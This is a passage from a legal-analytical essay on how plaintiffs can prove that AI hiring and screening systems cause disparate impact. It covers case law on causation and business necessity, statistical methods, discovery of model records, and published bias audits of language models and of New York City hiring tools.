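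The Court gave the requirement its current name in *Inclusive Communities*, the 2015 housing case. It wrote that a "robust causality requirement" protects defendants from liability for "racial disparities they did not create". It told judges to resolve weak cases promptly and warned that plaintiffs would struggle to prove causation if they challenged a one-time decision, if federal law left the defendant little choice, or if many factors shaped the outcome. But it did not say what makes causation robust, or when a defendant has "created" a disparity that began elsewhere in society.

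### How appeals courts read "robust causality"

In *Reyes v. Waples Mobile Home Park* (2018), a mobile home park in Fairfax, Virginia, began requiring every adult resident, not just the leaseholder, to prove legal status in the United States. Families that could not comply faced eviction. Four Latino couples sued under the Fair Housing Act. They cited figures showing that 36.4 percent of Latinos in Virginia lacked legal status, compared with 3.6 percent of everyone else. Latinos made up about 60 percent of the park's tenants, but 11 of the 12 tenants who had not complied.

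The trial judge thought the couples faced eviction because of immigration status, not ethnicity. The Fourth Circuit reversed two to one, reasoning that a defendant can always point to a neutral reason for a neutral rule, so if such a reason broke the causal chain, disparate impact claims would become claims of intentional discrimination. Judge Barbara Keenan dissented because the park had not caused Latinos to be the largest undocumented group in the area, a fact she called "geographical happenstance". The trial judge then accepted the park's justification for the policy, but the couples won a second appeal six years after the first, according to Justia's *Reyes v. Waples Mobile Home Park Limited Partnership* (2024).

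In *Inclusive Communities Project v. Lincoln Property* (2019), the Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, took a position much closer to Keenan's. Apartment owners in the Dallas area refused tenants who paid with federal housing vouchers, and a fair housing group argued that this fell more heavily on Black renters. The court upheld the dismissal because the group had alleged no facts suggesting that the policy made Black people the dominant group of voucher holders, or showing how the area's racial makeup had changed since the policy began. It distinguished *Reyes* because a change in enforcement there had put more Latinos at risk of eviction than before.

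Other circuits have added their own requirements. According to the Fifth Circuit, the Eighth Circuit expects plaintiffs to allege from the start that the policy is "artificial, arbitrary, and unnecessary", which makes them address part of the defendant's justification in their own case. The Ninth Circuit's *Southwest Fair Housing Council, Inc. v. Maricopa Domestic Water Improvement District* (2021) requires proof that the challenged policy, "and not some other factor or policy", caused the effect. The plaintiffs met that standard but still lost the case.

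The Second Circuit (2025) does not use the "robust" standard. In *Saint-Jean v. Emigrant Mortgage*, a jury had found that a bank discriminated by making loans with an 18 percent default interest rate disproportionately to Black and Hispanic homeowners. The court agreed that defendants are not liable for disparities they did not cause, but held that ordinary causation is enough. It noted that it had earlier upheld liability for a disparity that came from socioeconomic differences the defendant had not created. Emigrant (2025) asked the Supreme Court to clarify robust causality or overrule *Inclusive Communities*, and the Court declined on January 12, 2026 (Orrick (2026)). Law360's *Employment Authority* reports that another disparate impact case is headed to the Court.

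This disagreement matters for any AI system that relies on proxies. Suppose the logistics company's system favours applicants who live within fifteen miles of its warehouse. Under *Reyes*, the applicants need to show that this rule rejects Black applicants more often. Under *Lincoln*, the company could reply that it did not segregate the surrounding neighbourhoods.

That reply is hard to reconcile with *Griggs*. Duke Power had not created North Carolina's gap in high school graduation either, and the Supreme Court still held the company's diploma rule unlawful. *Lincoln* interpreted the Fair Housing Act, so a Title VII plaintiff in Texas can argue that *Griggs* controls. The Office of Legal Counsel, however, would apply robust causality to Title VII as well.

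### Which explanations break the causal chain

A gap in outcomes can come from who applied, differences in measured qualifications, the model, or the people who act on its output. Several usually contribute at once.

The system did not cause the disparity if differences in who applied explain all of it. For example, an employer is not responsible for a low overall selection rate among Black applicants if those applicants mostly sought its most competitive jobs and were selected for each job at the same rate as white applicants. The exception is when a practice deterred people from applying or steered them toward different jobs.

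Differences in qualifications rule out causation only if the plaintiffs are not challenging how the system uses those qualifications. If 5 percent of the people qualified for a job are nonwhite, a workforce that is 5 percent nonwhite is not evidence of a disparity. But if the applicants say that the system gives too much weight to unbroken employment, a difference between groups in employment gaps only explains how the system excludes them. The employer can defend that weighting as job-related, but that is a separate issue from causation.

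The claim is meant to reach disparities that come from the model. Outside courts that follow *Lincoln*, it doesn't matter whether the model picked up the disparity from biased labels, sparse data or segregated housing.

Decisions by people who receive a system's output affect the liability of deployers and vendors differently. The logistics company is responsible for its own recruiters, so their involvement does not excuse it. The company can only use their involvement to show that the applicants blamed the wrong practice, for example because recruiters never looked at the scores. A customer's decision, however, may end a vendor's liability.

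That is how the vendor won in the Second Circuit's *CFHC v. CoreLogic Rental Prop. Sols* (2026). Carmen Arroyo wanted her son Mikhail to live with her in Connecticut after an accident left him with a brain injury. The property manager, WinnResidential, rejected him after CoreLogic's screening product reported a criminal record, which turned out to be a pending shoplifting charge. Arroyo argued that denials based on criminal records disproportionately affect Hispanic applicants.

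The court held that the Fair Housing Act can apply to screening companies but that CoreLogic had not proximately caused the denial. The proximate cause test limits liability to harm that occurs at the first step after the defendant's conduct, even if later harm was foreseeable. WinnResidential had chosen which offences counted and how many years back to search, hidden the full report from its on-site staff, and made the final decision.

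CoreLogic's product filtered records by the landlord's criteria. A machine-learned ranking supplies its own criteria, so its vendor is closer to the cause of a rejection. The Second Circuit also recognised that a decision-maker who acts as a "mere conduit" for someone else does not break the chain of causation. The court was discussing a theory about biased supervisors, but a recruiter who sees only a score and always follows it fits the description of a "mere conduit" better than WinnResidential did.

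Judge Lin went further when she approved a collective action over age discrimination in *Derek Mobley v. Workday, Inc* (Northern District of California, 2025). She thought common evidence could prove causation regardless of how much weight each employer gave the recommendations, because all the applicants allegedly had to "compete on unequal footing". That reasoning fails for any employer that ignored the recommendations.

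### Comparing applicants within each job

Combining results from different employers can make a neutral system look discriminatory, just as combining results from different versions of one system can. Suppose employer X advances 50 percent of every group and employer Y advances 10 percent of every group, and that group A applies mostly to X and group B mostly to Y:

| | Group A advanced | Group B advanced |
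|---|---|---|
| Employer X | 400 of 800 (50%) | 100 of 200 (50%) |
| Employer Y | 20 of 200 (10%) | 80 of 800 (10%) |
| Combined | 420 of 1,000 (42%) | 180 of 1,000 (18%) |

The combined impact ratio is 0.43 and the gap is nearly twelve standard errors, even though neither employer treats the groups differently. This is Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern in combined data disappears or reverses within each part. The best-known real example comes from the University of California, Berkeley, which admitted 44 percent of the men and 35 percent of the women who applied for graduate study in 1973. Peter Bickel and colleagues found in 1975 that women had tended to apply to departments that rejected most applicants of both sexes.

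Pooling results across jobs can falsely suggest discrimination in a case like *Workday*, where the applicants sought thousands of different jobs. If older people apply more often for senior posts with few openings, they will be rejected more often even if the system doesn't use age. Pooling can also hide discrimination if the disadvantaged group mostly applies for jobs with high selection rates.

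An expert can avoid both errors in the same way as with changing versions of a system, by comparing actual with expected selections for each job and then adding up the differences. The standard method is the Mantel–Haenszel test. For each job, let n₁ and n₂ be the numbers of applicants from groups A and B, N the total, m the number who advanced and O the number from group B who advanced. Then:

E = n₂m / N

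V = n₁n₂m(N − m) / [N²(N − 1)]

Z = Σ(O − E) / √ΣV

E is the number from group B who would advance if group made no difference, and V measures how much that number would vary by chance. Z gives the total difference across all jobs in standard deviations. Suppose the two employers did treat group B slightly worse:

| | Group A advanced | Group B advanced | Expected from group B | Shortfall | V |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
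| Employer X | 400 of 800 (50%) | 84 of 200 (42%) | 96.8 | 12.8 | 40.0 |
| Employer Y | 20 of 200 (10%) | 56 of 800 (7%) | 60.8 | 4.8 | 11.2 |

The shortfall at Y is only 1.4 standard deviations, which is weak evidence on its own, and the one at X is barely 2. The two shortfalls add up to 17.6 people, or about 2.5 standard deviations. Pooling the applicants without separating them by employer would have given a shortfall of 140 people, eight times as many.

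The test can miss a disparity because a disadvantage in some jobs cancels an advantage in others, so the expert also has to check whether the differences point the same way across jobs. If the system itself suggests jobs to people, a comparison within each job will not show whether it steers one group towards the jobs with the worst odds.

### What an expert can test

The most direct evidence comes from rerunning stored applications through the deployed model with one input changed. At the logistics company, an expert could set everyone's distance from the warehouse to ten miles and leave the rest of each application unchanged. Among applicants who live nearby, 36 percent of each race advance, so if distance explains the whole gap, both races would advance at that rate in the rerun. If the company could still interview only 2,160 people, both rates would be 27 percent.

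This test isolates how distance affects the model's scores, but it does not show that anyone acted on them. It can also create impossible applicants. If the expert moves a graduation date from 1990 to 2015 but keeps the jobs held in between, the résumé will be unlike any in the training data, and the new score may reflect that oddity instead of age. The expert has to change related entries together, and needs the version of the model that scored the real applicants.

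Comparing outcomes before and after an employer activates the system can capture its effect on actual decisions. Workday's customers can switch Candidate Skills Match on or off, so records of activation dates may exist. Suppose the gap between younger and older applicants' selection rates grows from 4 to 10 percentage points after activation, but only from 4 to 6 at similar employers without the feature. An expert would attribute 4 of the 6 added points to the feature. Workday's own comparison of employers with and without its features does not include selection rates by age.

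The estimate is reliable only if the age gap would have changed in the same way at both sets of employers without the feature. If an employer activated the feature in the same month it froze senior hiring, its age gap would widen even if the software had no effect.

A before-and-after comparison would supply the kind of evidence the Fifth Circuit found missing in *Lincoln*, but it would not settle the question in *Griggs*, which was whether the employer's current requirements disproportionately excluded Black applicants. Suppose the logistics company's recruiters used to advance 30 percent of white applicants and 15 percent of Black applicants, and the system now advances 30 and 18 percent. The system narrowed the gap, but it is now the practice that rejects Black applicants at a higher rate than white applicants. Duke Power's requirements also replaced open segregation, which was worse,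 and the Supreme Court still held them unlawful.

An expert can compare applicants just above and just below a cutoff to find out whether recruiters rely on scores. Suppose a system shows recruiters the label "good" for scores of 70 or more and "fair" for anything lower. Applicants who score 69 should be nearly identical to those who score 70. If recruiters interview 10 percent of the first group and 60 percent of the second, the label caused the difference. Published studies of recruiters can suggest how far people defer to software, but this test measures how far recruiters do so at the company being sued.

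The result does not show whether the scores disadvantage any group, so the expert has to combine it with a comparison of scores by group. If the share of applicants rated "fair" is 12 percentage points higher among older people, and the label lowers each person's chance of an interview by 50 points, the label would account for about 6 points of the gap in interviews. But this assumes that the label reduces the chance of an interview as much for someone who scored 30 as for someone who scored 69, which is unlikely, since recruiters might have rejected the weaker applicant anyway. The method also fails where recruiters work down a ranked list with no fixed cutoff.

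Retraining the model without a suspected proxy, such as distance, is a different test because it produces a new model. If the gap shrinks, distance was probably contributing to it. If the gap stays the same, distance may still have caused it in the deployed model, with other inputs producing it in the new one.

### Controlling for variables that are themselves proxies

Employers often answer a raw comparison with a regression, which estimates the effect of race while holding other variables constant. In *Bazemore v. Friday* (1986), a pay discrimination case, the Supreme Court held that a regression can be good evidence even if it omits some measurable variables. In AI cases, the harder dispute is over which variables an expert should exclude.

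If the logistics company's expert controls for distance, race will appear to have no effect, because both groups advance at the same rate at each distance. The same calculation made the gap between employers X and Y disappear, and it was appropriate there because applicants chose X or Y before either employer had done anything. It is misleading here because the logistics company's system uses distance to reject people, so controlling for distance removes the effect the applicants are trying to measure. The legal scholar Ian Ayres calls this error included-variable bias.

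Experts can safely control for factors outside the challenged practice, such as the job sought. Controlling for the model's own inputs is more contentious. Employers can fairly object that years of experience are a real qualification as well as an input, and that experts who ignore them would wrongly attribute differences between careers to the system. The Ninth Circuit's reference to "some other factor" gives this argument some support.

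Under Title VII, the employer has to prove that experience matters to the job. If the employer can control for experience in the statistical analysis while the court is still deciding causation, the applicants have to prove that experience does not matter, and the employer regains much of the advantage that Congress took away in 1991. Emigrant made a similar argument in *Saint-Jean*, relying on a 1975 decision to claim that borrowers had to show a disparity beyond the "inevitable result of disparity in income". The Second Circuit refused to require a jury instruction to that effect.

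One compromise is to control for experience only to the extent that it predicts performance. If the system gives ten years' experience twice the weight that the company's performance data support, the disparity caused by the extra weight would still count. But performance data exist only for people the company hired, and supervisors' ratings may carry the same bias as the model. An expert can at least report the gap with and without each disputed control. If the gap disappears only when the expert controls for distance, the applicants have identified the system's use of distance as what the company must justify.

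## Getting the evidence: records, outside tests and court-ordered disclosure

The reruns and comparisons that could prove causation depend on records held by the logistics company or its vendor. A rejected applicant usually cannot get these records until a complaint has survived a motion to dismiss.

An applicant first has to learn that software ranked them. New York City requires employers to tell candidates about certain automated tools, and Illinois added a notice duty for AI in employment decisions on January 1, 2026 (Washington Legal Foundation, 2026). Elsewhere, an applicant may have only a clue, such as the rejection Derek Mobley received 55 minutes after applying in the middle of the night.

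### What a complaint has to allege

Under *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007) and *Ashcroft v. Iqbal* (2009), a federal complaint must allege enough facts to make the claim plausible. Applicants must name the practice, say who uses it, and give some reason to think it falls more heavily on their group, but they do not have to prove a disparity yet.

Giving that reason is hard. In *Mandala v. NTT Data* (2020), two Black men lost job offers at a technology company because of felony convictions. Their complaint cited national figures showing that the justice system arrests and imprisons Black people at higher rates. The Second Circuit upheld the dismissal by two votes to one, because those figures might not describe people qualified for the company's jobs. The two men knew which rule had excluded them, but someone rejected by a résumé-ranking system usually doesn't, and so cannot look up national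 figures on it.

In *Mobley v. Workday*, Judge Lin accepted the plaintiff's many rejections as enough support for the race and age claims, but required the disability claim to name particular inputs. Applicants can find material for a complaint without the defendant's help. Vendors' patents and sales pages often describe what a product measures, and some employers publish bias audits that report selection rates by race and sex.

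### What to request

If the case goes ahead, it enters discovery, in which each side can demand information relevant to a claim or defence and proportionate to the needs of the case. The federal rules let a party test or sample electronic records as well as read them, so a request can include running the model.

| Record | Who usually holds it | What an expert can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Each application's score or rank, with the date and job | Vendor | Calculate selection rates within each job |
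| Logs of which profiles recruiters opened | Vendor | Check whether recruiters relied on the ranking |
| Interviews, offers and rejections | Employer | Connect scores to outcomes |
| Every model version, with its dates of use | Vendor | Rerun applications through the version that scored them |
| Cutoffs, automatic rejections and features switched on | Both | Separate the employer's choices from the vendor's |
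| Training data and labels | Vendor | Look for biased labels and thin samples |
| Internal bias tests | Both | See what each firm measured and which alternatives it tried |
| Applicants' answers about race, sex and age | Employer | Avoid estimating group membership |

For a system built on a language model, the plaintiffs also need the prompt, meaning the instructions and documents the system sends to the model with each résumé. Changing the prompt's wording can alter the ranking even if the model stays the same. Experts should repeat each run, because identical requests can return different answers.

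A plaintiff who sues only the vendor has to subpoena each employer separately for the rest of the evidence, which offsets some of the advantage of bringing a single case.

Records also disappear. EEOC rules require employers to keep applications and other hiring records for one year, and to keep everything relevant to a charge until the dispute ends. California requires four years for data from automated-decision systems. Neither rule guarantees that anyone will keep a working copy of an old model. If a vendor rents its language model from another company, that company may retire it during the case. The plaintiffs' lawyers should therefore ask in their first letter for a copy to be preserved. A judge can order measures to make up for lost electronic evidence, but can tell a jury to assume the evidence was unfavorable to the party that lost it only if that party meant to deprive the other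 side of it.

### Trade secrets and privilege

Vendors often object that their models are trade secrets. Federal law has no absolute privilege for trade secrets, so courts usually issue a protective order. The plaintiffs' lawyers and experts can then examine the model but can't show it to competitors or, often, to their own clients. The parties still dispute how much access the experts get.

Limited access to an algorithm can be useless. In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), teachers challenged ratings that the district had based on a private company's algorithm. The teachers' expert saw some of the source code under a protective order but could not reproduce any teacher's score. The judge did not make the company reveal its trade secrets, but allowed the teachers' due process claim to go to trial because they had no meaningful way to check their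 ratings. Private employers have no constitutional duty to provide due process. Plaintiffs suing one should ask to run applications through its model, because an expert can learn more about a disparity that way than by reading the code.

Employers may also object that their internal bias tests are legally privileged. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) suggests having lawyers conduct "a privileged review of current bias audits". Attorney-client privilege protects communications made to get legal advice, and a related rule protects material prepared for expected litigation. A bias test that a lawyer ordered for either purpose may stay secret.

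Under *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981), the underlying facts do not become privileged because a lawyer analysed them. The applications, scores and outcomes remain open to discovery, and the plaintiffs' expert can run the same calculation. A company that cites a favourable test in its defence also risks having to disclose the rest of its testing. Routine checks by a vendor's engineers are hard to present as legal advice. In *University of Pennsylvania v. EEOC* (1990), the Supreme Court refused to create a new privilege for confidential tenure reviews, although the university argued, much as employers do about bias tests, that disclosure would make reviewers less candid.

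### Outside audits of language models

Researchers can test general-purpose language models without anyone's permission, and the results of these tests have changed quickly. Kyra Wilson and Aylin Caliskan ran the best-known early audit in 2024, measuring how closely three models matched résumés to job descriptions when only the name changed. White-associated names had the advantage in 85 percent of the tests and female-associated names in only 11 percent. These figures count how often one group came out ahead, not by how much.

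Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, found a different pattern in newer models. They took about 6,000 real postings for entry-level jobs and created 24,024 pairs of candidates who were identical except for a distinctively Black or white name. Fourteen models answered yes or no on whether each candidate should get a phone screen. OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo, from May 2023, gave both candidates the same answer in 94 percent of pairs. In the rest, it chose only the white candidate 953 times and only the Black candidate 443 times, a gap of 2.12 percentage points across all pairs.

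None of the thirteen later models significantly favoured white names. Nine favoured Black names, by 0.4 to 3 points, although two of those results could be due to chance given the number of tests. The other four, including GPT-5.4-mini from March 2026, showed no clear gap. Most of the later models also favoured women, by up to 5.8 points. The authors suggest that developers' efforts to correct bias first overshot and then settled near neutrality. That is plausible, but only one model in the panel is from the earlier generation.

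Whether a gap of this size would matter legally depends on what share of candidates a model advances. If it advances 90 percent of white candidates, a 2.12-point gap gives an impact ratio of 0.98. If it advances 10 percent, the ratio is 0.79.

Changing the task can reverse the direction of the disparity. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) made twelve versions of each of 2,484 résumés, varying gender and ethnicity but not work history, education or skills. They asked five mostly older models to estimate a salary. On average, every model gave estimates 1 to 2.8 percent higher for the male versions. Part of this gap came from stereotyped adjectives the researchers had added, such as "decisive" for men and "empathetic" for women. When both versions used the same adjectives, the male name, title and pronouns still raised the estimate in three of four models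 told to act as an ordinary recruiter, but in only one of four told to act as a senior expert. Differences by race were less consistent.

The employer's own text can also affect the results. In a 2025 experiment by Karvonen and Marks, which Keita and colleagues review, simple instructions to avoid bias stopped working once the researchers added realistic context. Gaps in interview rates then reached 12 percentage points, favouring Black and female candidates. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) reports that job postings with assertive wording lowered six models' scores for women, and that warmer wording partly reversed the effect. But the main cause of bias in that study was an explicit label stating the candidate's group, which real résumés seldom include.

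Lending has had fewer such tests. In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Large Language Model Mortgage Underwriting* (2024), Bowen and colleagues gave leading models of the time 1,000 real loan applications, varying the stated race and credit score. Black applicants needed credit scores about 120 points higher to be approved at the same rate as white applicants. Telling the models to use no bias largely removed the approval gap. Like the early hiring audits, this is evidence about models that lenders may no longer use.

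### What an audit is worth in court

A plaintiff needs an expert to present one of these papers to a jury, and Federal Rule of Evidence 702 requires the side offering the expert to show that the opinion probably rests on sufficient facts and reliable methods. In *General Electric v. Joiner* (1997), an electrician blamed PCBs for his lung cancer, and his experts relied partly on studies of infant mice injected with massive doses. The Supreme Court allowed the trial judge to exclude the experts' opinions because the gap between the studies and his case was too wide. A study of GPT-3.5-turbo under a researcher's prompt leaves a similar gap, because the defendant may use another model and its own prompt, apply a cutoff, involve a recruiter, and delete names before running the model.

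A larger problem is that these audits can miss disparate impact even when the tested model matches the deployed one exactly. They change only the name, while disparate impact often comes from other information in the application. If an auditor swapped the names on all 8,000 applications to the logistics company, the rankings would stay the same, because the system favours people who live near the warehouse and doesn't use names. The auditor would find no gap, even though the system advances 30 percent of white applicants and 18 percent of Black applicants.

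For the same reason, a vendor cannot refute a disparate impact claim by pointing out that current models slightly favour Black names. Black applicants could get a one-point advantage from their names and a much larger disadvantage from their addresses or work histories. A name-swap audit is better evidence of whether the model reacts to race directly, a question closer to disparate treatment.

Outside audits are more useful earlier in a case. If a vendor advertises that it uses a particular model, an audit of that model can help make a complaint plausible and help the plaintiffs decide what to request. Once they have the deployed version, its prompt and real applications, their expert can repeat the researchers' method on the system that rejected them and run the tests that can detect proxies.

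### Whether recruiters follow biased advice

Deployers and vendors often reply that a person made the final decision. In the 2025 paper *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues tested how much protection that person provides. They asked 528 people to choose candidates for 16 jobs from equally qualified white, Black, Hispanic and Asian men, with recommendations from a simulated AI. Participants with no AI advice or neutral advice chose white and non-white candidates at equal rates. When the advice was moderately biased in either direction, their choices followed it. When it was severely biased, they picked the AI's preferred candidates about 90 percent of the time, according to HRD's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*.

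The participants' equal choices without AI suggest that the advice caused the later disparity, not their existing preferences. But they weren't filling real vacancies, and the candidates were equally qualified, so they had little reason to overrule the system. Recruiters might resist bad advice more often if they know the job, and less often if they have hundreds of résumés to read in a few hours.

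An expert could use the experiment to explain why human review may not remove a model's disparity. The experiment did not measure how often the logistics company's recruiters departed from the ranking, but their logs would show this. According to HRD, 80 percent of organisations that use AI hiring tools say they reject nobody without human review, so most cases will involve a dispute over the effect of that review.

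### New York City's published audits

Local Law 144, which New York City has enforced since July 2023, is meant to produce evidence before anyone sues. Covered employers must get an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary and notify candidates. The auditor reports selection rates and impact ratios by race and sex, but not by age or disability. The law doesn't require any particular result, so an employer can publish an impact ratio of 0.5 and keep using the audited tool.

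Few employers publish anything. The city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on it alone, gives it more weight than any other factor or lets it override human judgment. Employers decide for themselves whether their use of a tool meets this test. The absence of an audit therefore does not prove that an employer broke the law, a situation that *Null Compliance* (2024) calls "null compliance".

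*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) found 116 published audits by November 2024, after hundreds of hours of searching. Only about 2 percent of Fortune 500 companies had one. In 53 percent of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.80. An audit that reports many small combined groups can produce a low ratio by chance, so this does not mean half of the tools discriminate. Still, a rejected applicant could quote a low ratio for a large group in a complaint, and the employer could not claim privilege over an audit published on its own website.

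The data behind the ratios are often poor. The law lets auditors pool results from several employers, so a company's published audit may include few or none of its own applicants. Some auditors used test data instead, and at least one generated applicants' scores with a random number generator. But pooling can occasionally help plaintiffs. A vendor that pooled its customers' data to show that a tool is fair will find it harder to argue that each customer's version must be analyzed separately.

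Missing information about race or sex affected 83 percent of the audits. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how far it could change the results. If s people from a group advanced out of n whose group is known, and x applicants gave no answer, the group's true selection rate could be as low as:

s / (n + x)

Suppose 100 of 400 applicants known to be Black advanced, or 25 percent, compared with 30 percent of white applicants. The impact ratio is 0.83. If another 200 applicants did not state their race, and all of them were Black and rejected, the selection rate for Black applicants falls to 100 of 600, or about 17 percent, and the ratio falls to 0.56. When the researchers assumed that applicants with missing data had the same demographic mix as the others, 28 percent of the published ratios were below 0.80. Under the extreme assumption used in this example, 70 percent could be.

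The city has done little to correct these problems. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller called enforcement by the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection "ineffective". DLA Piper reports that when the comptroller's auditors placed test calls about hiring tools to the city's 311 hotline, 75 percent never reached the department. The department had checked 32 published audits and found one problem, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 in the same set. The department accepted most of the comptroller's recommendations. Mills (2026) reports in *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law* that the department has since opened its own investigations and issued fines, but Mills does not name any employer that paid one.

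### A right to one's own file

In *Kistler v. Eightfold AI*, two job applicants are trying to get the information under a different law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA). Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik sued the hiring-software vendor in California in January 2026, and the case is now in federal court there. They allege that Eightfold collected data on more than a billion workers, gave applicants a "Match Score" and applied labels such as "team player" and "introvert" before any person saw their applications, according to Akin Gump's *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use* (2026) and Bloomberg Government's *AI Hiring Tools Violate Federal Law*.

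The plaintiffs argue that these profiles are consumer reports under the Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970, which also covers background checks for jobs. If they are right, employers would need an applicant's permission to obtain a profile and would have to give the applicant a copy before rejecting them because of it. The applicant could then dispute any errors. The plaintiffs don't have to prove that the scores were biased, and they could recover $100 to $1,000 for each wilful violation, as the National Law Review explains.

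Eightfold denies the allegations and says it uses data that candidates intentionally shared or its customers provided. A similar argument worked for LinkedIn, whose reference-search feature helped employers find an applicant's former colleagues. In its *Order Granting Motion to Dismiss* (2015), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that LinkedIn gathered people's work histories to share them as its members wished, not to make consumer reports. The *Kistler* plaintiffs can answer that nobody joined Eightfold to get a score. In 2024 the CFPB said such scores are probably consumer reports, but it later withdrew that guidance, according to TechSpot's *Lawsuit targets AI hiring systems used by Microsoft and Salesforce*. Mills described no ruling on the theory as of October 2026.

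Winning would help applicants less than it first appears. The Act entitles people to request their file from a reporting agency, but it exempts "risk scores or predictors", which could include a Match Score. The copy of the report that an employer must provide before rejecting an applicant is therefore a more promising route. One person's file could establish that a particular system scored that person and what data it used, but it cannot show a disparity between groups. In *Workday*, the company says most members of the age collective have no evidence that its AI ever screened them, and files like these would have settled much of that dispute.

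### Workforce reports and the cost of secrecy

The EEOC has collected annual workforce reports from large private employers since 1966. The reports now count employees by race, sex and job category. In July 2026 the EEOC proposed ending these reports and five similar ones for bodies such as unions, schools and local governments. It argued that collecting the figures without any specific allegation encourages employers to balance their numbers by race and may be unconstitutional. Under the proposal, investigators could still request demographic records when examining a charge.

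The main report would have limited value in an AI hiring case even if it survived. It counts employees but not the applicants a system rejected, and it doesn't record age. Title VII also bars the EEOC from publishing an individual company's report before legal proceedings begin. The report can prompt an investigation, for example if a company employs far fewer Black supervisors than similar firms nearby, but the EEOC no longer pursues disparate impact. Applicants would lose more if the agency rescinded the Uniform Guidelines, which tell employers to keep records of how their selection methods affect each race and sex. Without such records, experts would more often have to estimate race from names and addresses.

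European law gives employers a stronger reason than American law does to explain their decisions. In *Danfoss* (1989), men at a Danish company earned 6.85 percent more than women on average, and employees could not tell how the company set individual pay supplements. The European Court of Justice held that when a pay system is wholly opaque and women in a fairly large group earn less on average, the employer has to prove that the system does not discriminate. In *Meister* (2012), a company rejected an engineer twice and would not say whether it had hired someone else or why. The court held that the engineer had no right to see the other candidate's file, but that refusing all information can count towards a presumption of discrimination. An American employer can refuse the same request before a lawsuit without creating such a presumption, and the applicant still has to plead a plausible disparity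 to get discovery.

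## The business-necessity defence

If applicants prove that the system caused the disparity, Title VII requires the employer to prove that using it is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity". Congress left both phrases undefined in 1991, and the earlier Supreme Court decisions it told courts to follow vary in strictness. Appeals courts have since disagreed about how strict the test is.

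### How strictly courts read the words

*Griggs* states the test in both strict and looser terms. The Court called business necessity "the touchstone", but it also required only "a manifest relationship to the employment in question", which seems less demanding than necessity.

*Albemarle Paper Co. v. Moody* (1975) is still the most useful decision on what counts as proof. A North Carolina paper mill used two general ability tests to select workers for its skilled lines. Four months before trial, it hired an industrial psychologist, who spent half a day at the plant and designed a study comparing 105 employees' test scores with their supervisors' rankings. The Supreme Court agreed that an employer can justify a test by showing that it correlates significantly with important elements of the work, but it found this study badly flawed. The tests predicted the rankings in some groups of jobs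 and not in others, and nobody could tell what criteria the supervisors had used. The study also covered experienced white workers, mostly near the top of their lines of promotion, while the mill gave the tests to newcomers, many of them Black. A vendor that trains a résumé model on a client's current staff can easily repeat all these mistakes.

The Court was strict again in *Dothard*, where it wrote that a discriminatory practice must be necessary to safe and efficient job performance. Alabama lost because it had no evidence linking its height and weight minimums to the strength it said guards needed. Two years later, in *New York City Transit Authority v. Beazer* (1979), the Court was much more lenient. It accepted a ban on employing methadone users, even in jobs with no safety risk, because the ban served the authority's general goals of safety and efficiency.

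The Third Circuit, which covers Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware, has taken the strictest position. *Lanning v. SEPTA* (1999) concerned a requirement by Philadelphia's transit authority that applicants for its police force run a mile and a half in twelve minutes. In 1991, about 12 percent of women and almost 60 percent of men passed. The authority argued that fitter officers are better officers. The court held that this was not enough, because a cutoff has to measure the minimum qualifications necessary to do the job successfully. The authority won in a second appeal in 2002, with evidence that people who passed the run met its standards for police tasks 70 to 90 percent of the time, compared with 5 to 20 percent for those who failed.

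The same court adapted this test to predictions of risk in *El v. SEPTA* (2007), which concerned a driver dismissed over a forty-year-old homicide conviction. An employer that screens for risk must show that its policy accurately distinguishes applicants who pose an unacceptable risk from those who don't. The transit authority won mainly because the driver had no expert to rebut its expert evidence. Many AI systems make predictions of this kind, so *El* may matter more for them than *Lanning*.

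Other courts have required less of employers. In *Spurlock v. United Airlines* (1972), the Tenth Circuit lightened the employer's burden for jobs that demand great skill and put lives at risk, and allowed United to require its flight officers to have a college degree and 500 flight hours. In *Lopez v. City of Lawrence* (2016), the First Circuit upheld a written promotion exam for Boston police sergeants, although the trial judge thought the exam only narrowly met the standard.

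This difference would matter to the logistics company, whose cutoff reflects how many people its recruiters can interview. The company probably cannot show that everyone below the line would fail as a supervisor. In Boston, it could argue that the score picks better candidates than chance would. In Philadelphia, the applicants would reply that this is the "fitter is better" argument again. The company's best answer there is that it has to choose among qualified people somehow, a problem that a pass-fail running test does not raise.

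### Lighter tests for age and housing

*Meacham v. Knolls Atomic Power Laboratory* (2008) is the leading case on the "reasonable factor other than age" defence. A government contractor scored salaried staff on performance, flexibility and critical skills, added points for years of service, and laid off 31 people, 30 of them over 40. The Supreme Court held that the employer must prove the defence. This helps plaintiffs because the employer usually holds the evidence about a scoring system. But the Court also held that the business-necessity test does not apply in age cases. A company that gives lower scores to people with long careers because senior people tend to leave sooner might therefore win with evidence that would fail under Title VII. The factor would still have to be reasonable and not simply a proxy for age.

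Under *Inclusive Communities*, housing defendants have "leeway to state and explain the valid interest served by their policies". The Supreme Court compared this justification to business necessity but allowed considerations that are hard to quantify, such as a neighbourhood's character. The defendant still needs evidence. In the second *Reyes* appeal, the mobile home park said it checked residents' immigration status to avoid prosecution for harbouring people without legal status. The Fourth Circuit found no realistic risk of prosecution and rejected the justification.

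### Three ways to validate a score

Validation is evidence that a selection method measures or predicts job performance. The Uniform Guidelines of 1978 recognise three kinds, and courts have mostly followed them.

**Criterion validation** compares scores with a measure of job performance, called the criterion. It suits machine learning best, because vendors already test models on records held back from training. But that test measures only how well the model predicts its label. If the label is recruiters' past choices, a high result means that the model reproduces those choices, which are not a measure of job performance. To validate the scores, the employer would have to compare them with the later work of the people it hired.

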